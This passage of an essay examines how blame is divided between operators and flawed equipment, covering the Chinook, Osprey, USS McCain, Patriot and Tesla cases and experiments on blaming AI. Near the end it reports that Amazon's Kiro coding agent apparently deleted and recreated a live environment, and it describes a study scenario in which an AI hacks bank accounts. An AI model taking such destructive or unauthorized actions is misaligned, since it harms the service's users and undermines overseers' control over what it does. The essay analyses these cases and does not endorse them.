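| House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2000 | No doubt whatsoever | The evidence did not justify the finding of gross negligence |
| House of Lords committee, 2002 | No doubt whatsoever | Day and Wratten were not justified in finding negligence |
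| Philip review, 2011 | No doubt whatsoever | The government should set the finding aside |

Day and Wratten made the harshest finding under the strictest standard of proof, although a stricter standard should make findings of fault rarer. The Scottish judge, using the loosest standard, could not even say that the crew's choice of climb had caused the crash. They differed partly over whose doubts counted. Day and Wratten asked whether they themselves had any doubt. Philip and colleagues held that a reasonable doubt in anyone's mind was enough to rule out a finding of fault, and that even a speculative doubt could be. The Board's own doubts should therefore have stopped its superiors from finding the crew at fault.

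The RAF's lawyers had not helped. The officer they sent to Day's headquarters had not seen the report before and could not find out where the rule came from. He advised that the standard "can be whatever the RAF considers that it requires".

### Where the rule came from

The rule dated from 1983, when an RAF working party under Air Commodore D. J. Hine reported on how boards of inquiry handled blame. Hine's group heard that aircrew in emergencies were staying too long in the cockpit trying to fix the problem, because they expected a board to find them negligent if they ejected. Some may have died as a result. The group also learned that commanders had interfered in inquiries into flying that they themselves controlled.

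Hine originally wanted to take investigations away from the chain of command. Commanders resisted, and the strict standard of proof was one of the few changes he secured. In 1986 W. H. Tench, a former head of Britain's civil air accident investigators, also criticised commanders' involvement in a report for the Ministry of Defence. He complained that station commanders and other senior officers sometimes changed a board's findings, and doubted that their rank gave them better insight into an accident. The ministry made no further changes until 1997, when, partly because of the dispute over the Chinook, it barred boards from assigning blame for deaths and serious injuries.

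The ministry still defended the finding against Tapper and Cook. It said it would reconsider if someone produced new evidence, but critics complained that the existing evidence fell short of the RAF's own standard. Malcolm Rifkind, who was Defence Secretary in 1995, recalled that his first briefing had not mentioned the Board's disagreement with its superiors. He later came to think the finding was unfair but could not persuade a successor to reopen the matter. In July 2011 another Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, set the finding aside and apologized to the pilots' families, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011).

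### What clearing the pilots did not prove

In its statement, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government also warned that Philip's review did not explain why the helicopter crashed. Removing a finding of negligence does not establish a design defect, and the evidence for one is mixed.

The RAF had put the helicopter into service in a hurry. ZD576 was a Chinook HC-2, an upgraded model whose engines had a new digital control system. In 1993 the government's test establishment at Boscombe Down could not verify the system's software and declined to support the aircraft's release. The Ministry of Defence released it that November with restrictions, including a weight limit to let it land safely if an engine failed. Crews then reported false warnings and engines that surged or shut down on their own, mostly on the ground, and the flight manual was incomplete. Shortly before the accident,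 Boscombe Down stopped flying its own HC-2.

ZD576 reached Northern Ireland two days before the crash. Tapper had asked for a delay because he felt unprepared to fly it, and his superiors refused.

Cable found that both engines were running normally at the time of the accident, so an engine failure is an unlikely cause. A false warning could have distracted the crew without leaving a trace. A fault in the flight controls is a more plausible direct cause. Fittings that held parts of the controls in place had come loose on this helicopter before, and most of them were found detached in the wreckage. Cable could not tell whether they detached before the impact or because of it. Crew error remains the most likely explanation, as the Board thought, but nobody can rule out the alternatives.

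The families of the dead say in their petition, *Justice for the 29*, that the helicopter had "fatal software flaws" and that test engineers had called the software "positively dangerous". The engineers' doubts are well documented, but the link to the crash is the families' inference. MyFinanceReporter's *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer refused a public inquiry because he considered the crash a tragic accident and six inquiries enough. The government has sealed some files until 2094. The families replied with 110 unanswered questions and said they would take the government to court.

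By the summer of 2026 the Chinook families were disputing claims that it was too late for an independent review, according to Morning Star's *MoD 'cannot be allowed to win' over Chinook crash inquiry, say families*. They were still seeking one that September (Baker, 2026, *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM*). A new inquiry might show who approved the flight and what they knew about the aircraft. It is much less likely to establish the cause, because no recording was ever made and investigators have already examined the wreckage at length.

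### The Osprey at Marana

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. On the night of 8 April 2000, during an operational test at Marana, Arizona, an Osprey rolled over and crashed as it came in to land, killing 19 Marines. Another Osprey in the same exercise hit the ground and skidded 100 yards, according to Marine Corps Times (2016).

The Osprey that crashed had little forward speed and was descending at about 2,000 feet a minute, well over twice the limit of 800 in its manual. A rotor that sinks too fast into its own downwash loses lift, a condition called *vortex ring state*. This usually makes an ordinary helicopter drop. The Osprey has a rotor at each wingtip, so if only one loses lift, the aircraft rolls.

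The Osprey program had planned to test high rates of descent at 103 combinations of speed, weight and other conditions. To save time and money, managers cut the plan to 49, and test pilots flew 33, according to a 2001 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. So although the pilots at Marana had a limit on their rate of descent, the Marine Corps only partly understood what happened beyond it.

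Military investigators did not find the pilots, Lieutenant Colonel John Brow and Major Brooks Gruber, guilty of any wrongdoing. But in a July 2000 news release, the Marine Corps called their drive to complete the mission the apparent "fatal factor". The pilots' widows and Congressman Walter Jones campaigned for years to change that verdict. According to The Hill's *The 13-year wait for 2 widows and a congressman*, Jones gave more than 150 speeches on the subject in the House.

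Early in 2016 Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, reviewed the earlier investigations and rejected the phrase. He wrote that human factors "undoubtedly contributed" (quoted in Alert 5, 2016), but that there had also been deficiencies in the aircraft's development. He concluded that it was impossible to name a single fatal factor.

Some accounts of the letter go further than Work did. POGO, a watchdog group, reported that the Pentagon had admitted the pilots did not cause the crash. The Hill's wording, that they were "not solely responsible", is more accurate. The pilots descended faster than the manual allowed, an operator error that contributed to the crash even if they did not deserve blame for it. The missing tests were a latent condition, which the program's managers had created to stay on schedule.

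### The *John S. McCain*

Early on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned suddenly into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the crowded Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died in the collision. The destroyer had a new touchscreen system for steering and propulsion.

A few minutes before the collision, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered the crew to transfer control of the propellers to a sailor at the next console. While doing this, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering to that console too. The crew had the system in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against such transfers. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked throughout. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the sailor at the next console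 slowed only the left propeller, because the controls for the two propellers were not linked. This swung the ship harder to the left.

A little over ten weeks later, the US Navy published *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), which attributes the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It also says that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console when steering failed. Two days later, Paradies (2017), in *Human Factors Issue in USS John S McCain Crash Not Specifically Identified*, used the Navy's own account of events to argue that it had treated a design problem as a training problem.

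The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for two years. Its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), puts the Navy's poor oversight of the ship first and the crew's mistakes second. In the 27 findings that PassageMaker reprints, the agency concluded that the touchscreen's design had made the crew's errors more likely, that the sailors were badly short of sleep, and that the bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles.

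The crew could hardly have followed missing instructions, but the Navy was right that they broke some existing rules. They did not warn nearby ships by radio, as the captain's standing orders required, and the NTSB thought pressing an emergency button would probably have prevented the collision. Sanchez had also rejected his officers' advice to post a larger, more experienced team before entering the strait.

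The trade journal Riviera named the touchscreens as the cause in a headline, which overstates the NTSB's view. The agency cited the backup mode but not the screens in its formal statement of probable cause. Nobody published a count of accidental transfers on other ships with the same consoles, which would have been the best test of the design. Still, the Navy decided to replace touchscreen throttles with mechanical ones.

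The Navy charged Sanchez with negligent homicide but dropped that charge when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and a judge ordered him to forfeit $6,000 in pay, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*. The judge told him that the "single overarching failure" was in understanding how the console worked. Task & Purpose observed that the plea spared the Navy a public discussion of its training and staffing problems. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was not on the bridge, admitted training the sailors inadequately and lost a rank, USNI News (2018) reported. Butler said that he had never been formally trained on the system himself, according to Stars and Stripes.

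### How long the corrections took

| Case | Officials blame the operators | Officials or outside investigators revise the verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | April 1995 | July 2011 | 16 years |
| Osprey | July 2000 | Early 2016 | Nearly 16 years |
| *John S. McCain* | November 2017 | August 2019 | 21 months |

The NTSB could publish its view without the Navy's agreement. In the other two cases, only the department that had blamed the pilots could withdraw the verdict. In the Chinook case, an independent judge disagreed with the RAF in March 1996, less than a year after the finding, but the Ministry of Defence did not have to accept his opinion. Most of the delay in withdrawing that verdict therefore came after outsiders had identified the weakness of the case against the pilots.

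Independence may not explain the whole difference. Investigators could inspect the *McCain*'s consoles and hear from surviving crew what they had done, but the pilots of the Chinook and the Osprey had died and could not defend themselves.

A false public verdict can also outlast the danger from the equipment. After another fatal Osprey crash in December 2000, the program resumed testing high rates of descent and added a warning for pilots descending too fast. Brow's and Gruber's families waited more than a decade longer for the Pentagon to change its account.

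### Why armed forces investigate themselves

Speed is one good reason for a service to investigate its own accidents. A commander with other ships of the same type at sea can't wait two years for advice, and the Navy's early report did identify the lack of training. Secrecy is another reason. The Chinook's passengers were intelligence officers, and the Navy redacted parts of the NTSB's report on the *McCain*. That report shows that an outside body can investigate a collision involving a warship, but the service keeps some control over what the public learns. Outside evaluators of AI companies face the same difficulty.

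Armed forces also have expertise that outsiders lack. Pulford, for example, had flown Chinooks for 2,000 hours. But investigating a crash takes different skills from flying, and Tench found that complete novices commonly ran the RAF's inquiries. The RAF partly solved this by asking civilian investigators to examine the wreckage, but Day then set aside their chief caveat.

The strongest reason for letting commanders judge fault is discipline, because a commander is responsible for the people under him and needs to be able to remove a careless pilot. But he may also be responsible for the training, the schedule and the aircraft. The Public Accounts Committee noted that Day and Wratten were responsible for keeping the Chinook flying, and questioned how objective they could appear, though not their integrity. The Bureau of Ordnance had a similar conflict of interest when it judged its own torpedo.

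About two weeks after the Board finished its report, Wratten wrote to his commanders that he would not tolerate carelessness or indiscipline among aircrew. Both he and Day denied that it had influenced Day's decision, and Day said he had thought the letter unnecessary.

### Keeping safety apart from punishment

The usual answer to this conflict is to hold separate inquiries. Tench reported that boards were more likely to reach the truth when they looked only for causes, because witnesses who feared blame were less open. He also doubted that punishment deterred pilots much, since the risk of sudden death already made them careful.

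Safety and criminal inquiries need different levels of certainty. A safety investigator who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lever confused the pilot should probably recommend changing it, because an unnecessary change would do little harm compared with another crash. It would be outrageous for a court to convict someone on the same probability. A board that does both jobs may ignore a plausible hazard because it lacks proof, or condemn a person on evidence that justifies only a design change.

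In 1994, British law already prevented anyone from using evidence given to a board of inquiry against a surviving airman in disciplinary proceedings, and prosecutors had to present the case afresh. A dead pilot had no such hearing, so the board's verdict was final. Singapore's civil Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, which also examined the *McCain* collision, separates investigation from blame more clearly. Its report, *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), opens with a warning that nobody should use it to assign blame or liability.

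Separating safety investigations from legal ones can keep testimony from the public, including the families of the dead, because witnesses may be promised confidentiality. The Osprey pilots' families had to sue for records of how the Pentagon had come to blame the two men, according to UPI's *Lawsuit seeks records regarding 2000 V-22 Osprey crash* (2017). Separation also doesn't protect people completely, because prosecutors can still find leads in a safety report that names nobody.

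### The Pentagon's test office

An independent tester can find a defect before it causes an accident that might be blamed on the operator. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The office approves plans for realistic tests of major weapons and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. In November 2000 its director, Philip Coyle, reported that the Osprey could do its job but was not suitable for service, largely because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. His office had not prevented the crash at Marana seven months earlier. The tests that managers cut were part of the aircraft's development, which the Navy controlled.

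In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year and help weapons reach troops faster. Some duplication is plausible because the services have their own test agencies, but the office exists to check the work of those agencies, which belong to the services that want the weapons.

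The office had been overseeing more than 200 programs, about two per staff member. With 46 people, that would be more than four each, so the office must either examine each program less closely or drop some. The effect on the weapons was still unknown in late 2026. A defect that testers missed in 2025 may not reach large numbers of operators for several years, and the first reports of it could easily look like operator error. An earlier sign would be fewer weapons receiving a full independent test before the Pentagon commits to mass production.

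## Who is blamed when a person and an automated system fail together

It is even harder to tell operator error from a defect when the equipment does part of the operator's job. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down until just before the impact. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic brakes were off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment,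 a lesser offense.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person, such as a safety driver, can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Elish, an anthropologist, named this role after the crumple zone that protects a car's driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Elish's main cases are Three Mile Island, where early headlines blamed human error, and Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked that aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot and the computer's usual protection against stalling shut off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the plane fell into the sea about four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Pilots learn to lower the nose in a stall, so pulling it up was a serious operator error.

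The design of the aircraft made recovery harder. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus also knew that the sensors could ice up, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. French investigators described failures of both crew and equipment, while American news reports put the pilots' failures first.

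Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. American rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

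Not every automated failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and a newspaper blamed a computer mistake in its headline. Elish offers two explanations for why the technicians were not blamed. The news broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the maker, and the technicians' only sign of trouble was patients' complaints of pain.

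Elish drew on a few famous accidents and did not count headlines, so her work can't show how often the press blames the operator. She also did not compare her cases with accidents involving equipment that had no automation. Wartime officials wrote "100 percent pilot error" about a man whose fighter had a badly designed fuel switch and no computer, so people may blame whoever was at the controls, with or without automation. Headlines also don't show what readers concluded. Whether the blame was misplaced depends on how much control the operator had. The Uber driver had a good deal of control, since watching the road was her job, although people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them.

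### Drivers and automated cars

Awad and Levine (2020) noticed a similar pattern after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. A rumor spread, without evidence, that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. To find out whether people blame drivers more than machines even without such coverage, Awad and Levine wrote short accounts of imaginary crashes.

Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver deserved blame and how much each had caused the death.

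When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. In the first study, 786 American participants recruited online rated human drivers about 17 points higher than machines in these crashes, with blame and causation combined. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the same work, gives the average ratings.

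| Main driver and second driver, both at fault | Main driver's rating | Second driver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

The people in these stories got about the same blame rating whether they shared the car with a machine or with another person. The machines' ratings changed much more, falling by 10 to 15 points when a human was also at fault. Having a person in the car partly excused the machine without adding to the person's blame, whereas the image of a crumple zone suggests that the person absorbs the machine's blame.

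The effect was also much smaller in the best sample. Awad and Levine rewrote the crashes as realistic newspaper articles and gave them to 375 people recruited online, who rated the human 10.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. When the polling firm YouGov showed the same kind of articles to 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population, the gap was 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Awad and Levine warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that.

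### Handovers and bail

Avery reports a much larger effect in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read 16 accounts of crashes that followed a *handover*, in which a car's AI told the human driver to take the wheel. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5. In some accounts the AI had driven for a long time and handed over moments before the crash, but no version averaged above 28.

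Much of this may be reasonable, because the human was driving when each car crashed, sometimes half an hour or more after taking over. Avery also didn't include a version in which one person handed the wheel to another, so the car study can't separate a bias against humans from a tendency to blame whoever is driving.

His second experiment does include that comparison. He told 130 people about a court where a judge had to review each bail case personally but received a recommendation first. For half the participants the recommendation came from an AI, and for the rest from a human expert. In the story, a 26-year-old Black man was charged with assault, for which the usual bail was about $5,000. The adviser called him a high risk and recommended $40,000, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the court dismissed the charges. Researchers later concluded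 that racial bias might have affected the decision.

When the adviser was a human expert, participants divided the fault almost evenly, at 47 on a scale where 0 meant the judge was at fault and 100 meant the adviser was. When the adviser was an AI, the figure was 38. The judge did the same thing in both versions, so the nine-point difference is a fair measure of how much being an AI reduced the adviser's share of the fault. The effect was modest, about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

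A short explanation removed it. Avery gave 80 more people the AI version and told half of them about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands them a decision. Those who read the explanation put the fault at 49, and the others put it at 38. But the first group had just read, in plain terms, that handovers set people up to fail, so they may only have been repeating it. Jurors would presumably also hear a different account from the AI maker's lawyer.

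### When people blame the AI more

Newer experiments describe AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, and some suggest the opposite. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. Three groups of just over 50 people read different versions, and each person rated the user's blame and the AI's separately.

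| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whichever of the two had chosen the crime, which agrees with the results for crashes in which only one driver made a mistake. This finding is less informative about cases where a careless user and a faulty AI both contribute, because the user in the second version had only given a vague instruction. That user still got a rating of 50.

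How a story describes the AI also affects how much people blame the user. When Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as a language model directing a separate tool, the user's blame rating in the second version fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's about the same. An incident report that mentions only "the user" and "the AI" may therefore make the user seem more to blame than one that names everyone involved.

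A court can't hold an AI at fault because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors what should happen to the AI's share of the fault. In one of their four cases, an AI agent deleted a business's data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. (Amazon similarly attributed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro to user error.) The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not bear any fault, and divided it again.

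About 36 percent of the jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them, for example, had given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the company answered for its AI as an employer does for an employee, its share would rise to 55 and the others would stay the same. If everybody's share grew in proportion, a party with share s would end up with

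100 × s / (100 − a)

percent, where a is the AI's share. The user would then have 100 × 35 / 85, or about 41 percent. One of the three jurors followed the first rule and another followed the second. The last gave the victim 25 percent, the user 45 and the company only 30, less than before.

Under the first rule, some of the AI's blame passed to the victim or the user in 73 percent of the cases where the AI had any blame. Under the second, this happened in 27 percent, and the user got clearly more than a proportional share in only 16 of 95. Most of the shift toward users therefore comes from removing the AI and scaling up the other parties' shares in proportion. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the company should have to answer for everything its AI does.

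### What decides the direction

In these experiments, ratings depended most on who made a mistake. In Awad and Levine's first study, making a mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points, nearly four times the difference between the ratings of a human and a machine when both made mistakes.

Acting last seems to affect blame less than having the chance to prevent the harm. When both drivers were at fault, the second driver's rating ranged from about 7 points lower than the main driver's to 2 points higher, depending on the study. The hacking AI acted last in every version and still received less blame than a user who had ordered the crime. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors whether each party had a duty and an ability to prevent the harm. Among parties who had caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of this duty and ability received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons.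 Shuffling the jurors' figures at random would give 58 percent.

People also hold humans to a higher standard for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders got a rating of 87, while an AI that did it on a person's orders got 47. Avery thinks this is because people don't see a machine as a moral agent, able to do wrong. His participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100 and the judge's at 63, but those ratings were only weakly linked to fault. In the car study, people blamed the driver almost as heavily when the alternative was the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that made it (15.4), even though developers are moral agents. Nguyen and colleagues also found almost no relation between blaming an AI and believing that AI systems can plan or feel.

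Users can thus expect somewhat more blame than the AI when both make a mistake, but less when the AI does something nobody asked for. People often dispute what counts as a user's mistake. For example, a company that says the user should have checked the AI's work is recasting a failure by the AI alone as a failure by both.

### The Autopilot verdict

A real jury considered a similar question in a Florida case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

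McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted and settled separately with the victims, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with the crash. The company argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The victims' lawyers replied that the name Autopilot misled drivers.

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible, Claims Journal (2026) reported, which left 67 percent for McGee. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's share of the victims' losses was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

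Tesla, which had refused to settle for $60 million, asked for a new trial. Its lawyers wrote that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom denied the request in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged that court to throw out the verdict, objecting to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

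The jury gave the driver, McGee, 67 percent of the fault, about twice Tesla's share, which is consistent with the experiments. But it also blamed Tesla, which has to pay $243 million, and the jurors had heard far more about Autopilot than someone who reads a paragraph about an imaginary car. One verdict can't show whether juries in general are biased, particularly as Electrek calls it the first major victory over Tesla in a fatal Autopilot case. Measuring a bias would also require knowing the correct division of fault, which nobody does. McGee made a bad mistake, and 67 percent may be about right.

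### The Patriot batteries

Military crews have had even less time to correct a machine. The Patriot is an American air-defense system whose computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as threats or friends. On 23 March 2003, near the Iraq-Kuwait border, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

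In 2004 the Ministry of Defence published the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's computer had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

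The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defense. It criticized the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles, which covered types from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might have had. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. If they had held their fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

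The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a defense against heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 friendly coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions past as many as 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. The panel recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to support it.

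The Army had good reason to want a fast system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A crew that stops to question every alarm can also respond too late to prevent deaths.

Firing on the Tornado was an operator error, but neither inquiry named the crew as the main cause. So operators do not always become a moral crumple zone, even when one of them fired the weapon. The crew may have escaped the main blame partly because they had obeyed their orders and, unlike the Chinook's pilots, survived to explain what their screens had shown.

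### Requiring a human to approve

The Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so a rule that a human must approve each shot would not have saved it. Governments often propose such rules for military AI. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving every shot.

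Supporters of required approval argue that a person has to answer for a killing because a computer can't be court-martialed. An officer who must sign for each strike has a strong personal reason to check it and the authority to refuse. Without that signature, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each say the decision was somebody else's. Despite her criticism, Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't be.

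The counterargument is that a signature shows who approved a strike, but not that he could have known better. In Avery's experiment, the judge had to review every case. Participants put most of the fault on him even though judges in that court almost never departed from the AI's advice. Manufacturers can also use approval to shift blame to the person who gave it. In 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers confirm each automatic lane change by touching the turn signal. That might make a driver look in the mirror, but it would also make the lane change count as the driver's decision if anything went wrong.

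Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are mistakes, and an officer has to approve each one. If he has an hour for each target and his own sources of information, he might catch 15 of the mistakes. If he has 20 seconds and sees only what the AI shows him, he might catch one. In both cases, the records show a human approval for every strike, but in the second, he approved 19 wrongful strikes that he had almost no means of preventing.

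Both arguments can therefore be right about the same rule, depending on the time, information and training that the approver has. A military can measure this before a war with a kind of service test, by slipping known mistakes into an exercise run at combat speed and counting how many the officers refuse to approve. If good officers miss most of them, the approval is a weak safeguard, and the commanders who set those conditions deserve more of the blame for a wrongful strike than the officer who approved it.

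## Finding the cause of an AI failure

A military can plant mistakes in an exercise because it already knows the right answers. After a real failure nobody knows them, so an investigator has to work from the surviving records. An AI system can leave far better records than a torpedo did, but its maker usually holds them. The quality of the records and the maker's control over them both matter in a dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division of Amazon that rents computing power to other organizations.

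### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes. Kiro reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings the service ran on. GeekWire adds that a senior AWS employee described two recent outages as "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

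Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. The company had already told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It said Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

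TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted anything. The company did deny that a second outage affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon had good reasons to blame the permissions. Kiro could delete the environment only because the engineer's account could, so narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever Kiro tried to do. Engineers also routinely delete and rebuild test environments to clear a fault, and a tired engineer could delete a live one by mistake. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at a healthcare company, told TechTarget that nothing, AI or not, should have that much access without peer review.

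But "user error" may cover the actions of both the engineer who ran Kiro and the person who set the account's permissions, possibly an administrator months earlier. If so, the permissions were a latent condition that the engineer may not have known about.

Broad permissions also don't explain why Kiro's authorization step failed to prevent the deletion, because permissions determine what an account can do, not whether Kiro asks first. Perhaps the engineer approved the deletion, someone had turned off the requests, or Kiro didn't make one. Amazon didn't specify which in its statements, though its records presumably show what happened.

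### Applying the four methods to Kiro

For a service test, an investigator could build a copy of the environment with the same fault and the same permissions, and give the same version of Kiro the engineer's original instructions. One run would prove little, because a language model chooses its output partly at random and may act differently the next time. If Kiro deletes the environment in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one deletion in n runs is

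1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an action occurs in 1 percent of runs, it takes at least 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. If Kiro deleted the environment in 60 of the 299 runs, that would be strong evidence of a design defect. If it never did, the deletion rate would probably be below 1 percent.

A failure rate below 1 percent might still be too high. Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro. Suppose 10,000 engineers each gave it 20 tasks a week, and it wrongly deleted an environment in one task out of 100,000. That would mean two deletions a week, and a test of 299 runs would almost certainly miss the problem.

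An investigator using the metallurgists' method would compare the failed December session with successful ones in which Kiro worked on a live system with equally broad permissions, and look for the step where the December session diverged. Kiro might have misread an error message, for example, or mistaken the live environment for a test copy. Williams and Ellinger had no plates from ships that never cracked, but Amazon should have logs of many successful sessions. The engineer's instructions would deserve part of the blame if Kiro deleted environments only when instructions were vague, but not if it also did so after clear ones.

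Comparing operators means asking whether an engineer with the same access would have done the same thing. Amazon is probably right that one could have, but the useful question is how often. An investigator could give the copied environment to 30 engineers without Kiro. If Kiro deleted it in half its runs and none of the engineers did, that would settle the matter. For a rare action the trial is too small. Even if none of the 30 deleted the environment, the true rate among engineers could be as high as 9.5 percent, because

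(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

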